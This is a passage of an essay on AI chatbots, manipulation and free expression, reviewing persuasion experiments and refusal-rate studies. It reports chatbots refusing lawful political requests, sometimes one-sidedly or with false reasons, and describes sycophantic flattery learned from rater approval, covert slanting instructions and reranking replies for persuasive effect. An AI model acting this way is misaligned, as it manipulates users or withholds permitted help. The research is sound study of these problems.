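Carroll and colleagues don't combine incentive, intent, covertness and harm into a definition, because each has problems. A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to act on it, and one without an incentive may copy manipulative dialogue from novels in its training text. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but leaving it out would mean counting accidents as manipulation. Covertness raises Klenk's question about what must be hidden. Judging harm requires comparing how people changed with how they would have changed without the system, and Carroll and colleagues point out that people might have drifted to the left or to the right anyway.

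The harm criterion is the hardest to apply to contested questions. If a chatbot moves a thousand people towards supporting a hate speech ban, for example, anyone who calls that harmful has already taken a side on the ban.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Outcome harm results from persuasion, while process harm comes from the way the persuasion works. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, someone might follow good advice and give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. But only manipulation causes process harm, by damaging a person's ability to decide.

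They define an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to degrade the user's decision-making. The definition does not refer to intention or to whether the resulting opinion is good.

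That last feature is a large advantage for free expression. A regulator concerned with process can object to an invented statistic without having a view on hate speech law, while one concerned with political outcomes has to decide which opinions are harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line is less clear in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

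### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most traditional accounts assume that a manipulator has a purpose, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that the influence must be intentional. A chatbot may have no settled purpose. One response is that it therefore can't manipulate, or can do so only in a looser sense. Some philosophers speak of "manipulation-like" influence. This preserves the traditional concept but does little to help a user who has become certain of something because a chatbot flattered them.

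*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024), by contrast, defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. Inyoung Cheong, a legal scholar at Princeton, leaves out intention because many people shape a model, from data providers to platform operators, and harmful influence may emerge without any of them intending it. The drawback is that ordinary bias then counts as manipulation whenever it affects someone who hasn't noticed it, and few people are fully aware of what influences them in a chatbot's answer or a newspaper.

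The remaining replies look for the intention, or a substitute for it, somewhere in the chatbot's production and use.

**The developer.** If employees write a rule telling the chatbot to play down one side, they intend the slant in its answers. More often, a company wants people to keep using the product and takes little care over how the chatbot achieves that. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that this can be enough for manipulation between people, when someone aims to get their way and is reckless about the means. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects, much as courts in negligence cases consider what someone should have foreseen.

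The intention to manipulate may instead come from a business that deploys the model and puts manipulative instructions in the system prompt without the developer's knowledge. A user can also be the manipulator. Someone who asks a chatbot for five hundred deceptive posts about a hate speech bill is using it to manipulate the people who read them.

Carroll and colleagues describe how training could produce manipulation even if no person intends it. When post-training relies on human raters, the system's answer affects the rater's approval, and that approval determines the reward. Training then rewards whatever wins approval, including flattery and a confident tone that hides mistakes. If a system went on to adjust its behaviour to preserve its influence over people, that would be evidence of something like planning.

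On Klenk's account, people manipulate when they use a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person good reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* extends this to technology by replacing the manipulator's intention with the function a design fulfils. A website can function to keep people clicking even if nobody intended it to. A chatbot whose training rewarded agreement, warranted or not, fits this description well.

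Klenk's approach seems the most useful for identifying manipulation, because researchers can examine what training rewarded and how an answer works without having to know anyone's intentions. It is less useful for assigning blame, because a court would still have to look for a developer, deployer or user who intended the influence or was careless about it. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't excuse its designers.

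### Five hard cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the law should ban hate speech, and the reply contains only three accurate arguments against a ban. People who ask an open question normally expect to hear the main considerations, so on the hidden influence account this is manipulation unless the chatbot says it is giving one side. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the people who shaped the answer thought the missing arguments were relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion. The reply doesn't strictly bypass the user's reason, since they can think about the three arguments as carefully as they like.

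A chatbot might answer with sixty accurate facts in a few seconds, more than the user could check in an evening. Nothing about this is hidden. Noggle discusses manipulators who flood a person's attention with irrelevant information, but here every fact is relevant. The closest guidance comes from El-Sayed and colleagues, who note that arguments in technical language the audience can't understand are manipulation "masked as rational persuasion". An argument too long to check is similar, though not the same, because the user can ask for the five best points. Whether the answer is manipulative depends largely on why the chatbot gives so many facts. A lawyer preparing a case may want all sixty. If training favoured long lists because people tend to give in to them, the answer would count as manipulation under Klenk's test.

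In the third case, the user writes, "I think these bans are just censorship," and the chatbot replies with **flattery**: "You've noticed something most people miss." Researchers call the broader tendency sycophancy, adjusting answers to match the user's view whether or not it is correct. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which larger models were more sycophantic on political questions and even on arithmetic. They also cite a 1997 study by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, in which people sometimes viewed their interaction with a computer more favorably after it praised them.

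Sycophancy can make people more certain of their political views and shield them from objections. This influence is easy to overlook because it leaves people on the side they started on. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows them less information that contradicts that doubt. Mill's case for hearing opponents applies even when a user is right.

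Flattery is different from adapting an argument to a person. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of the mechanisms they study. A chatbot recommending the train can mention speed to someone in a hurry and emissions to someone worried about the climate, and both hear a real reason. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with both a supporter and an opponent of the ban. Flattery is a partly hidden influence because neither person can see that the other received the same praise. Noggle's account has more difficulty with flattery, and he concedes in the encyclopedia that charm offensives don't obviously involve trickery.

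The fourth case is **a refusal that hides a position**. The chatbot will write a post against a ban, but when the user asks for one in favour, it says that it doesn't write political content. This is deception because the stated reason is false. A bare "I can't help with that" is harder to classify. It conceals the chatbot's lean, but El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires content that is likely to convince someone, and a bare refusal has none. Repeated refusals may still have an effect. Cheong presents a simulated conversation, based on media reports, in which ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, avoids criticising Chinese policies but readily criticises other countries. A user who saw this pattern every day might conclude that there was less to criticise in China than elsewhere.

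Finally, suppose the business running the chatbot has given it **an undisclosed instruction to favour free speech**, and the chatbot follows it using sound arguments and no false statements. This is the clearest example of hidden influence among the five. It may not be manipulation on Noggle's account if the business believes in free speech and in those arguments, because it is then a sincere advocate. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the text itself would probably be rational persuasion, although they rank a lack of transparency among the riskiest mechanisms.

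Noggle's account is right about the arguments, since a secret sponsor doesn't make them any worse. But people also judge a source by whose interests it serves, and they read a campaign leaflet more warily than an encyclopedia. The hidden instruction keeps them from making that judgment, which is a good reason to object to it even when everything the chatbot says is true.

The table shows how each account would probably classify the five replies. Carroll and colleagues offer criteria but no single definition, so for their account the table gives the criterion most in doubt.

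| Account | One-sided answer | Sixty facts | Flattery | Refusal | Secret instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes, unless labelled | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle) | If insincere | If meant to distract | If insincere | If the reason is false | If insincere |
| Bypassed reason, read strictly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | If chosen only for effect | If chosen only for effect | Yes | If chosen only for effect | Not if chosen for good reasons |
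| Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | Harm | Covertness | Intent | Harm | Incentive |
| Process harm (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Probably | Possibly | Some risk | If the reason is false | Unclear |

No case gets a clear yes from every account, which is a reason not to pass laws that ban "manipulation" without defining it. Disclosure would deal with the secret instruction and help with the one-sided answer, but it would do nothing about the sixty facts. Some philosophers think we don't need a single definition. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the specific feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition of the forms the law should regulate is enough.

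### Freedom of thought and opinion

Manipulation most directly threatens freedom of thought and the closely related freedom of opinion. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, and Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions "without interference" separately from freedom of expression. The three-part test applies only to expression. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, confirmed that states may not restrict the right to hold opinions at all. This protection covers even those opinions about minorities that a state may punish people for expressing.

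The difference in treatment makes sense because a private opinion harms nobody, so the state has no harm to weigh against the freedom to hold it. Expression can damage other people's reputations or safety. Judges have also doubted that governments can control thought. Cheong quotes Justice Frank Murphy of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1942 that freedom to think is "absolute of its own nature" because even a tyrannical government can't control the workings of the mind.

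Cheong argues that AI has made Murphy's confidence outdated. People now think aloud to chatbots, often before they have made up their minds, so the replies can influence the opinions they form. Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* reports a 2025 talk in which she proposed a "Human-Centered First Amendment", which would protect developers' speech only so far as it serves the public's freedom to form ideas. She also compared users to a captive audience because about seven companies dominate the market. That comparison is weak, because users start these conversations and can end them. She acknowledged that companies could challenge rules against manipulation on free speech grounds and might well win.

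If manipulation violates an absolute right, governments could use that right as a pretext to ban persuasive speech. Officials might claim that they can suppress such speech without weighing competing interests. For example, a government with a hate speech bill before parliament could call a chatbot manipulative for arguing against the bill, and claim to be defending its citizens' minds.

Under human rights law, the absolute right to freedom of opinion limits what a state may do to people's thoughts. When a state restricts a company's chatbot to protect users, it also restricts expression, so the measure must still pass the three-part test. A government that suppressed an argument to stop citizens from agreeing with it would itself be interfering with their opinions.

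The threshold for violating the right also has to be high. The Human Rights Committee has said that states may not coerce anyone into holding an opinion, and coercion is much stronger than flattery. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, went further in 2021 and proposed that freedom of thought includes freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. His proposal leaves open which alterations are impermissible. Using Cheong's broad definition to decide would be dangerous, because nearly any effective argument could qualify if the user wasn't fully aware of its influence. Her own proposals are milder and include review boards for AI like those that oversee research on human subjects. She considers it unrealistic to eliminate manipulation entirely.

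People who are sure they are right could misuse even a narrow definition. The encyclopedia entry describes Sarah Skwire's criticism of a book on manipulative marketing. She suggested that its authors called sales practices manipulative because they thought the customers' choices were irrational. Similarly, someone who can't imagine a sensible person opposing a hate speech ban will be quick to suspect that a chatbot has manipulated the ban's opponents. Before imposing any restriction, a government should have to show how the chatbot affected its users' judgment, using evidence other than the opinions they ended up with.

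## How far chatbots change political opinions

Chatbots can shift political opinions considerably in a single conversation about politics, but much less when they slip political arguments into conversations about other topics. A 2026 field experiment measured both effects in the same group of people. Most earlier research measured only the first effect, by paying people to discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

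### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) in a sentence or two, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

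The eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit that compares a change with how widely people's answers vary. The open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. The open argument shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hints by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

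One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home page. The hints were also weak. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change any more than the others' did. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

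Secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak result. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no deliberate slant, without telling them which. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services and asked the chatbot for feedback.

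The slanted chatbots changed the budgets of both parties' supporters. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety spending by 6.6 points and raised education spending by 5.0. The results on opinions were less consistent. On topics that liberals usually favour, the liberal chatbot won no more support than the neutral one, which had already moved people in a liberal direction. Participants who noticed a slant seemed just as affected by it, although the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed.

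The main difference between the two experiments is that Fisher and colleagues made people discuss the topic. A side test by Velez and colleagues fits this explanation. They paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present it favourably. The users' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A hidden slant is therefore likely to matter most when the user raises the subject, for instance by asking whether the law should ban hate speech.

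Political questions make up a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Because so many people use chatbots, even these percentages amount to many conversations.

### How persuasive a full conversation is

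The best-known election experiments are by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, who published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Their chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American study had 2,306 participants, and the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

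Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved less in the other direction. Scientific American quotes Rand calling this "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. Voters in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points. Rand told AFP, whose report appears in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote.

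People may be easier to persuade on policies than on famous candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports on almost 77,000 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no such conversation, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

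Chatbots have become more persuasive relative to campaign advertising. In experiments from December 2024 onwards, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude models were about as persuasive as videos made by people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with four newer models. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advocate raised it by 13.5. The newer chatbots also wrote at least twice as much per conversation, so the gain may not be due only to better models. In both this experiment and a second one with even newer models, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least.

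Skilled human persuaders also change opinions less than chatbots do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including competitive debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

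| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. But the chatbot versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra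 signatures came mainly from people who already had. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by mobilising one side without changing anyone's mind.

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' study, support for the tuition policy initially rose by about 13 points, but only about 5 points of that rise remained after five weeks. The contest with expert persuaders had the longest follow-up, with participants answering again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

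### Where the persuasive power comes from

The *Levers* experiments varied five things that might make a chatbot persuasive: the factual claims it makes, its instructions, its post-training, its size and the information it has about the user.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

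Those figures are correlations, but the contest with expert persuaders included a more direct test. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Shorter, slower replies also differ in other ways, so the test can't show that facts alone made the difference.

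In the 2026 comparison of newer models, Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to provide facts and found that it didn't make the models more persuasive overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. In their analysis of the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion. Urging people to do something, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. That analysis is exploratory, and a chatbot may urge action mostly when someone already seems receptive.

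**Post-training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points in how much they changed opinions. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older and much larger GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's cooperation, and safeguards at the largest companies wouldn't stop them.

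A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion, less than half the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Telling the chatbot the user's initial opinion, age, party and other details made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

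In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans hold timed debates against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, in the statistical sense.

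The 81% figure describes odds, not the share of people who changed their minds, and the plausible range runs from 26% to 161%. The effect was too uncertain to establish on the topics where opinions were strongest. Message length may explain the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the listener mattered more than it would for a chatbot that can make 37 claims.

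### What happens to accuracy

The claims in the *Levers* conversations were mostly accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and the researchers checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate.

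False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness didn't increase. The inaccuracies may be a by-product, since a model told to produce one fact after another may run out of good ones. One of the team's training methods improved accuracy by almost five percentage points without making the models less persuasive, so developers may be able to limit the inaccuracies.

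Listeners are unlikely to correct for false claims themselves. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In the election experiments, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025). In a commentary accompanying the *Nature* paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models have instructions to be truthful. A chatbot that will argue for either side may therefore still produce worse arguments for one of them.

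### From points to votes

A shift of four points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 4% of people change their vote, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 still supports the same candidate. The following example estimates how many votes would change if a widely used chatbot quietly favoured candidate A over candidate B in an election with five million voters.

1. Assume that one voter in ten discusses the election with the chatbot, or 500,000 people. This is the most uncertain figure.
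2. Assume that half of them start out preferring B. That leaves 250,000 people whose votes could move to A.
3. Assume that a full, attentive conversation would move them four points towards A, as with Trump supporters in the American experiment.
4. Assume that ordinary use has a fifth of that effect, or 0.8 points. Velez and colleagues estimated that people who actually received hints about basic income moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open argument. Some fading is already in that estimate, because the hints came at various times over eight weeks.
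5. Assume that each point changes the votes of 1% of these people. In Canada and Poland, a shift of about ten points went with about one in ten respondents switching.
6. Assume that everyone votes and that no other influence pushes back.

The result is 0.8% of 250,000, or 2,000 changed votes. Each vote moves from B to A, so the gap between them changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.08% of all votes cast, which would decide only an extremely close election.

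The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. If the full four points lasted until election day, 10,000 people would switch. If the effect were also ten points, as in Canada and Poland, 25,000 would switch, enough to change the gap by one percentage point. But if only one voter in a hundred discussed the election with the chatbot, the original estimate would fall to 200. The one-fifth reduction may be too large for people who ask the chatbot directly how to vote. The fifth assumption may be too generous in a country where most voters are firmly committed.

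Chen and colleagues also estimated how many votes a campaign could win by paying to reach people. They ran an advertisement on Meta, the owner of Facebook, offering $1 to anyone who would talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement reaching 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, if the conversations worked as well as those in the experiment. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by video advertising, but video advertising is much easier to expand.

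### Why the experiments may mislead

Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But people who sign up for research may be more willing to hear a chatbot out than the 99% who ignored the Meta advertisement.

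Studies probably also overstate the effects because participants are paid for their attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain with a real YouTube advertisement. The median estimate was about 14%, and estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. That question was about videos, and nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots that people choose to consult.

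Opinions in these experiments are also self-reported. A participant who has just heard twenty arguments for a policy may give the answer the researchers seem to want, particularly since, according to Nature Asia, people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This can't explain the whole effect, because some of it lasts for months and people also signed petitions and gave away money. However, those actions required little commitment and did not include voting.

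The experiments generally expose people to one persuader at a time. In an election, voters also hear from the other campaign, their families and perhaps a rival chatbot, and two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out. Opponents could also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions and found that it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. This finding is somewhat at odds with the budget experiment, in which some participants noticed a slant and followed it anyway.

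Other limits of the study by Velez and colleagues suggest it may understate how much chatbots can change opinions. Its chatbot had deliberately restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion. A company willing to risk discovery could instruct or train a chatbot to persuade more forcefully, and a chatbot that someone had trusted for years might have more influence than one they had used for a month.

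### Facts, persuasion and manipulation

If much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the facts it gives, a rule against persuasive chatbots would also restrict information. A limit on how far a chatbot may change opinions would apply even to rational persuasion, so an answer about real hate speech prosecutions could exceed the limit because its evidence was good.

The findings on accuracy weaken this objection. Someone persuaded by 22 claims, six or seven of them false, has received misinformation along with the facts. If false claims persuade as well as true ones and people can't tell them apart, a change of opinion is poor evidence that someone has weighed the case well.

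Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways the number of claims could persuade people, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular listener. Both would be compatible with rational persuasion. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The chatbot would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is one of the conditions for manipulation in the Google DeepMind definition. The answer with sixty accurate facts raises the same problem, and measuring how far opinions moved won't resolve it.

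How a developer makes a chatbot persuasive may help show whether it is manipulative. One tool drafted a dozen replies and sent the one most likely to change the user's mind, whether or not it gave good reasons. That closely fits Klenk's account of manipulation, even if every sentence the tool sent was true. Instructing a chatbot to present the best available evidence doesn't fit his account in the same way, although it can produce a similar shift in opinion.

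Suspicion is more justified when a chatbot tries to get people to act. In the second petition experiment, supplying information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Asking for small commitments before larger ones raised it by 20.6 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7. A rule against that kind of pressure would deprive users of less information than a rule against changing their minds.

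## What chatbots refuse to say, and how it is measured

Researchers concerned about free expression ask chatbots for lawful but controversial text and count how often the chatbots fail to supply it. Since 2024, they have reported refusal rates ranging from zero to more than half of requests. The results vary partly because chatbots differ and have changed over time, and partly because researchers have made different requests and counted the replies in different ways.

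### How a reply becomes a number

A researcher first has to choose topics. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues agreed among themselves on a list of current disputes, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in professional women's tournaments. A hand-picked list focuses on topics where refusals seem likely, so the refusal rate depends heavily on who chose the topics. Random news headlines give a more ordinary sample, but many raise questions that no chatbot would avoid.

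The researcher then chooses a task for the chatbot, such as listing one side's arguments, writing a post or giving a yes-or-no opinion, and labels the replies. Some researchers call a refusal "hard moderation" and use "soft moderation" for replies in which the chatbot argues the other side instead.

Studies define refusal differently, so a 20% refusal rate in one may not mean the same as 20% in another. If a user asks for a post supporting a hate speech ban and the chatbot writes one opposing it, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues would count that as a refusal, while other researchers record it separately as redirection. If the chatbot writes the requested post but adds some objections, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues would accept it. An earlier study from the same think tank also accepted a 147-word reply from a chatbot called Pi, which used 55 words for the arguments the user wanted and 92 to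 explain why they were wrong. A stricter study might reject both replies.

Most of the recent tests also send prompts directly to the model through a developer interface (API) instead of using the chatbot. This usually leaves out the system prompt that a product such as ChatGPT adds. To check whether this mattered, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues typed 12 prompts into each model's public chat page and found no significant differences. Twelve prompts are enough to detect a large difference, but a modest one could easily be missed.

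### Fewer refusals than in 2024

In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) put 28 prompts to five chatbots through their public websites. The chatbots refused 41% of the requests on average. They supplied 94% of the arguments requested but 39% of the Facebook posts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote none of the 18 posts requested of it.

Many refusals applied to only one side of a dispute. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, and none wrote a post against it. Yet in a 2023 Gallup poll, 69% of Americans said transgender athletes should play only on teams matching their birth gender. ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts, although OpenAI's own screening tool flagged only one as a breach of the company's policies.

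In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test, giving each of eight models 64 prompts, for a total of 512. They requested one side's arguments in 24 of the 64 prompts and a Facebook post in the other 40. On average, the models provided the requested content about 83% of the time. The last column of the table shows each model's place in a wider ranking of "free-speech culture".

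| Model | Arguments supplied | Posts supplied | All prompts | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 3 |
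| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | 8 |

The three companies covered by both studies all became more open. Google's rate rose from 46% to 91%, Anthropic's from 36% to 73%, and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. The second study used more prompts and a developer interface, so the exact size of the increases is uncertain. But these differences in method can hardly explain why Claude went from writing none of the requested posts to writing more than half.

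Small gaps between models mean little, because the researchers submitted each prompt only once and a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. GPT-5's lead over Claude, for example, comes from four prompts. The pattern in the Chinese models is more convincing. Only DeepSeek and Qwen refused to set out arguments, and all of those refusals concerned topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or the status of Taiwan.

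The ranking covers more than what a chatbot will write. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored 27 questions worth up to 66 points, and the prompts accounted for only 16 of those points. The rest covered areas such as public commitments to free speech, written policies, training transparency and support for many languages. Mistral's model therefore came sixth even though it supplied 95% of the requested text, while GPT-5 came second with 80%. Grok received the highest score for terms and policies, 11 out of 16, although its developer, xAI, was the only company with no specific policy on hate speech or disinformation. For someone choosing a chatbot to help write a controversial post, the results for posts are relevant and the ranking is not.

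The Future of Free Speech campaigns for free expression, and its team chose the prompts and filled in the questionnaires. The team also sent its answers to the companies for comment and published the replies, which makes selective reporting easier to catch. The group's outlook probably matters more in deciding what earns a good score. A model that writes every post gets full marks, even if some of the posts are misleading.

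### Posts that argue the other side

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro tried to avoid hand-picking topics in their chapter for The Future of Free Speech (2025). Their test worked as follows:

1. They randomly chose 50 headlines from those they had collected from 30 popular American news sources in June 2025.
2. AI models turned the headlines into 264 opinion questions, such as whether Trump's tariffs could cause long-term economic instability in Europe.
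3. GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each wrote four replies to every question: a direct answer arguing yes, another arguing no, and a social media post for each side.
4. GPT-4o labelled the side each reply took, and the researchers compared it with the side they had requested.

None of the four models refused anything. Their direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but the posts were less reliable. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time, Grok 6% and Gemini 3%. Requests for a "yes" post went wrong less often. GPT-4o argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

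A slightly newer version of DeepSeek had refused a fifth of the prompts in the 512-prompt test. The results are compatible, because contradictory replies counted as refusals in that test and its prompts were chosen to include topics such as Tiananmen. A random American headline is much less likely to touch on such topics.

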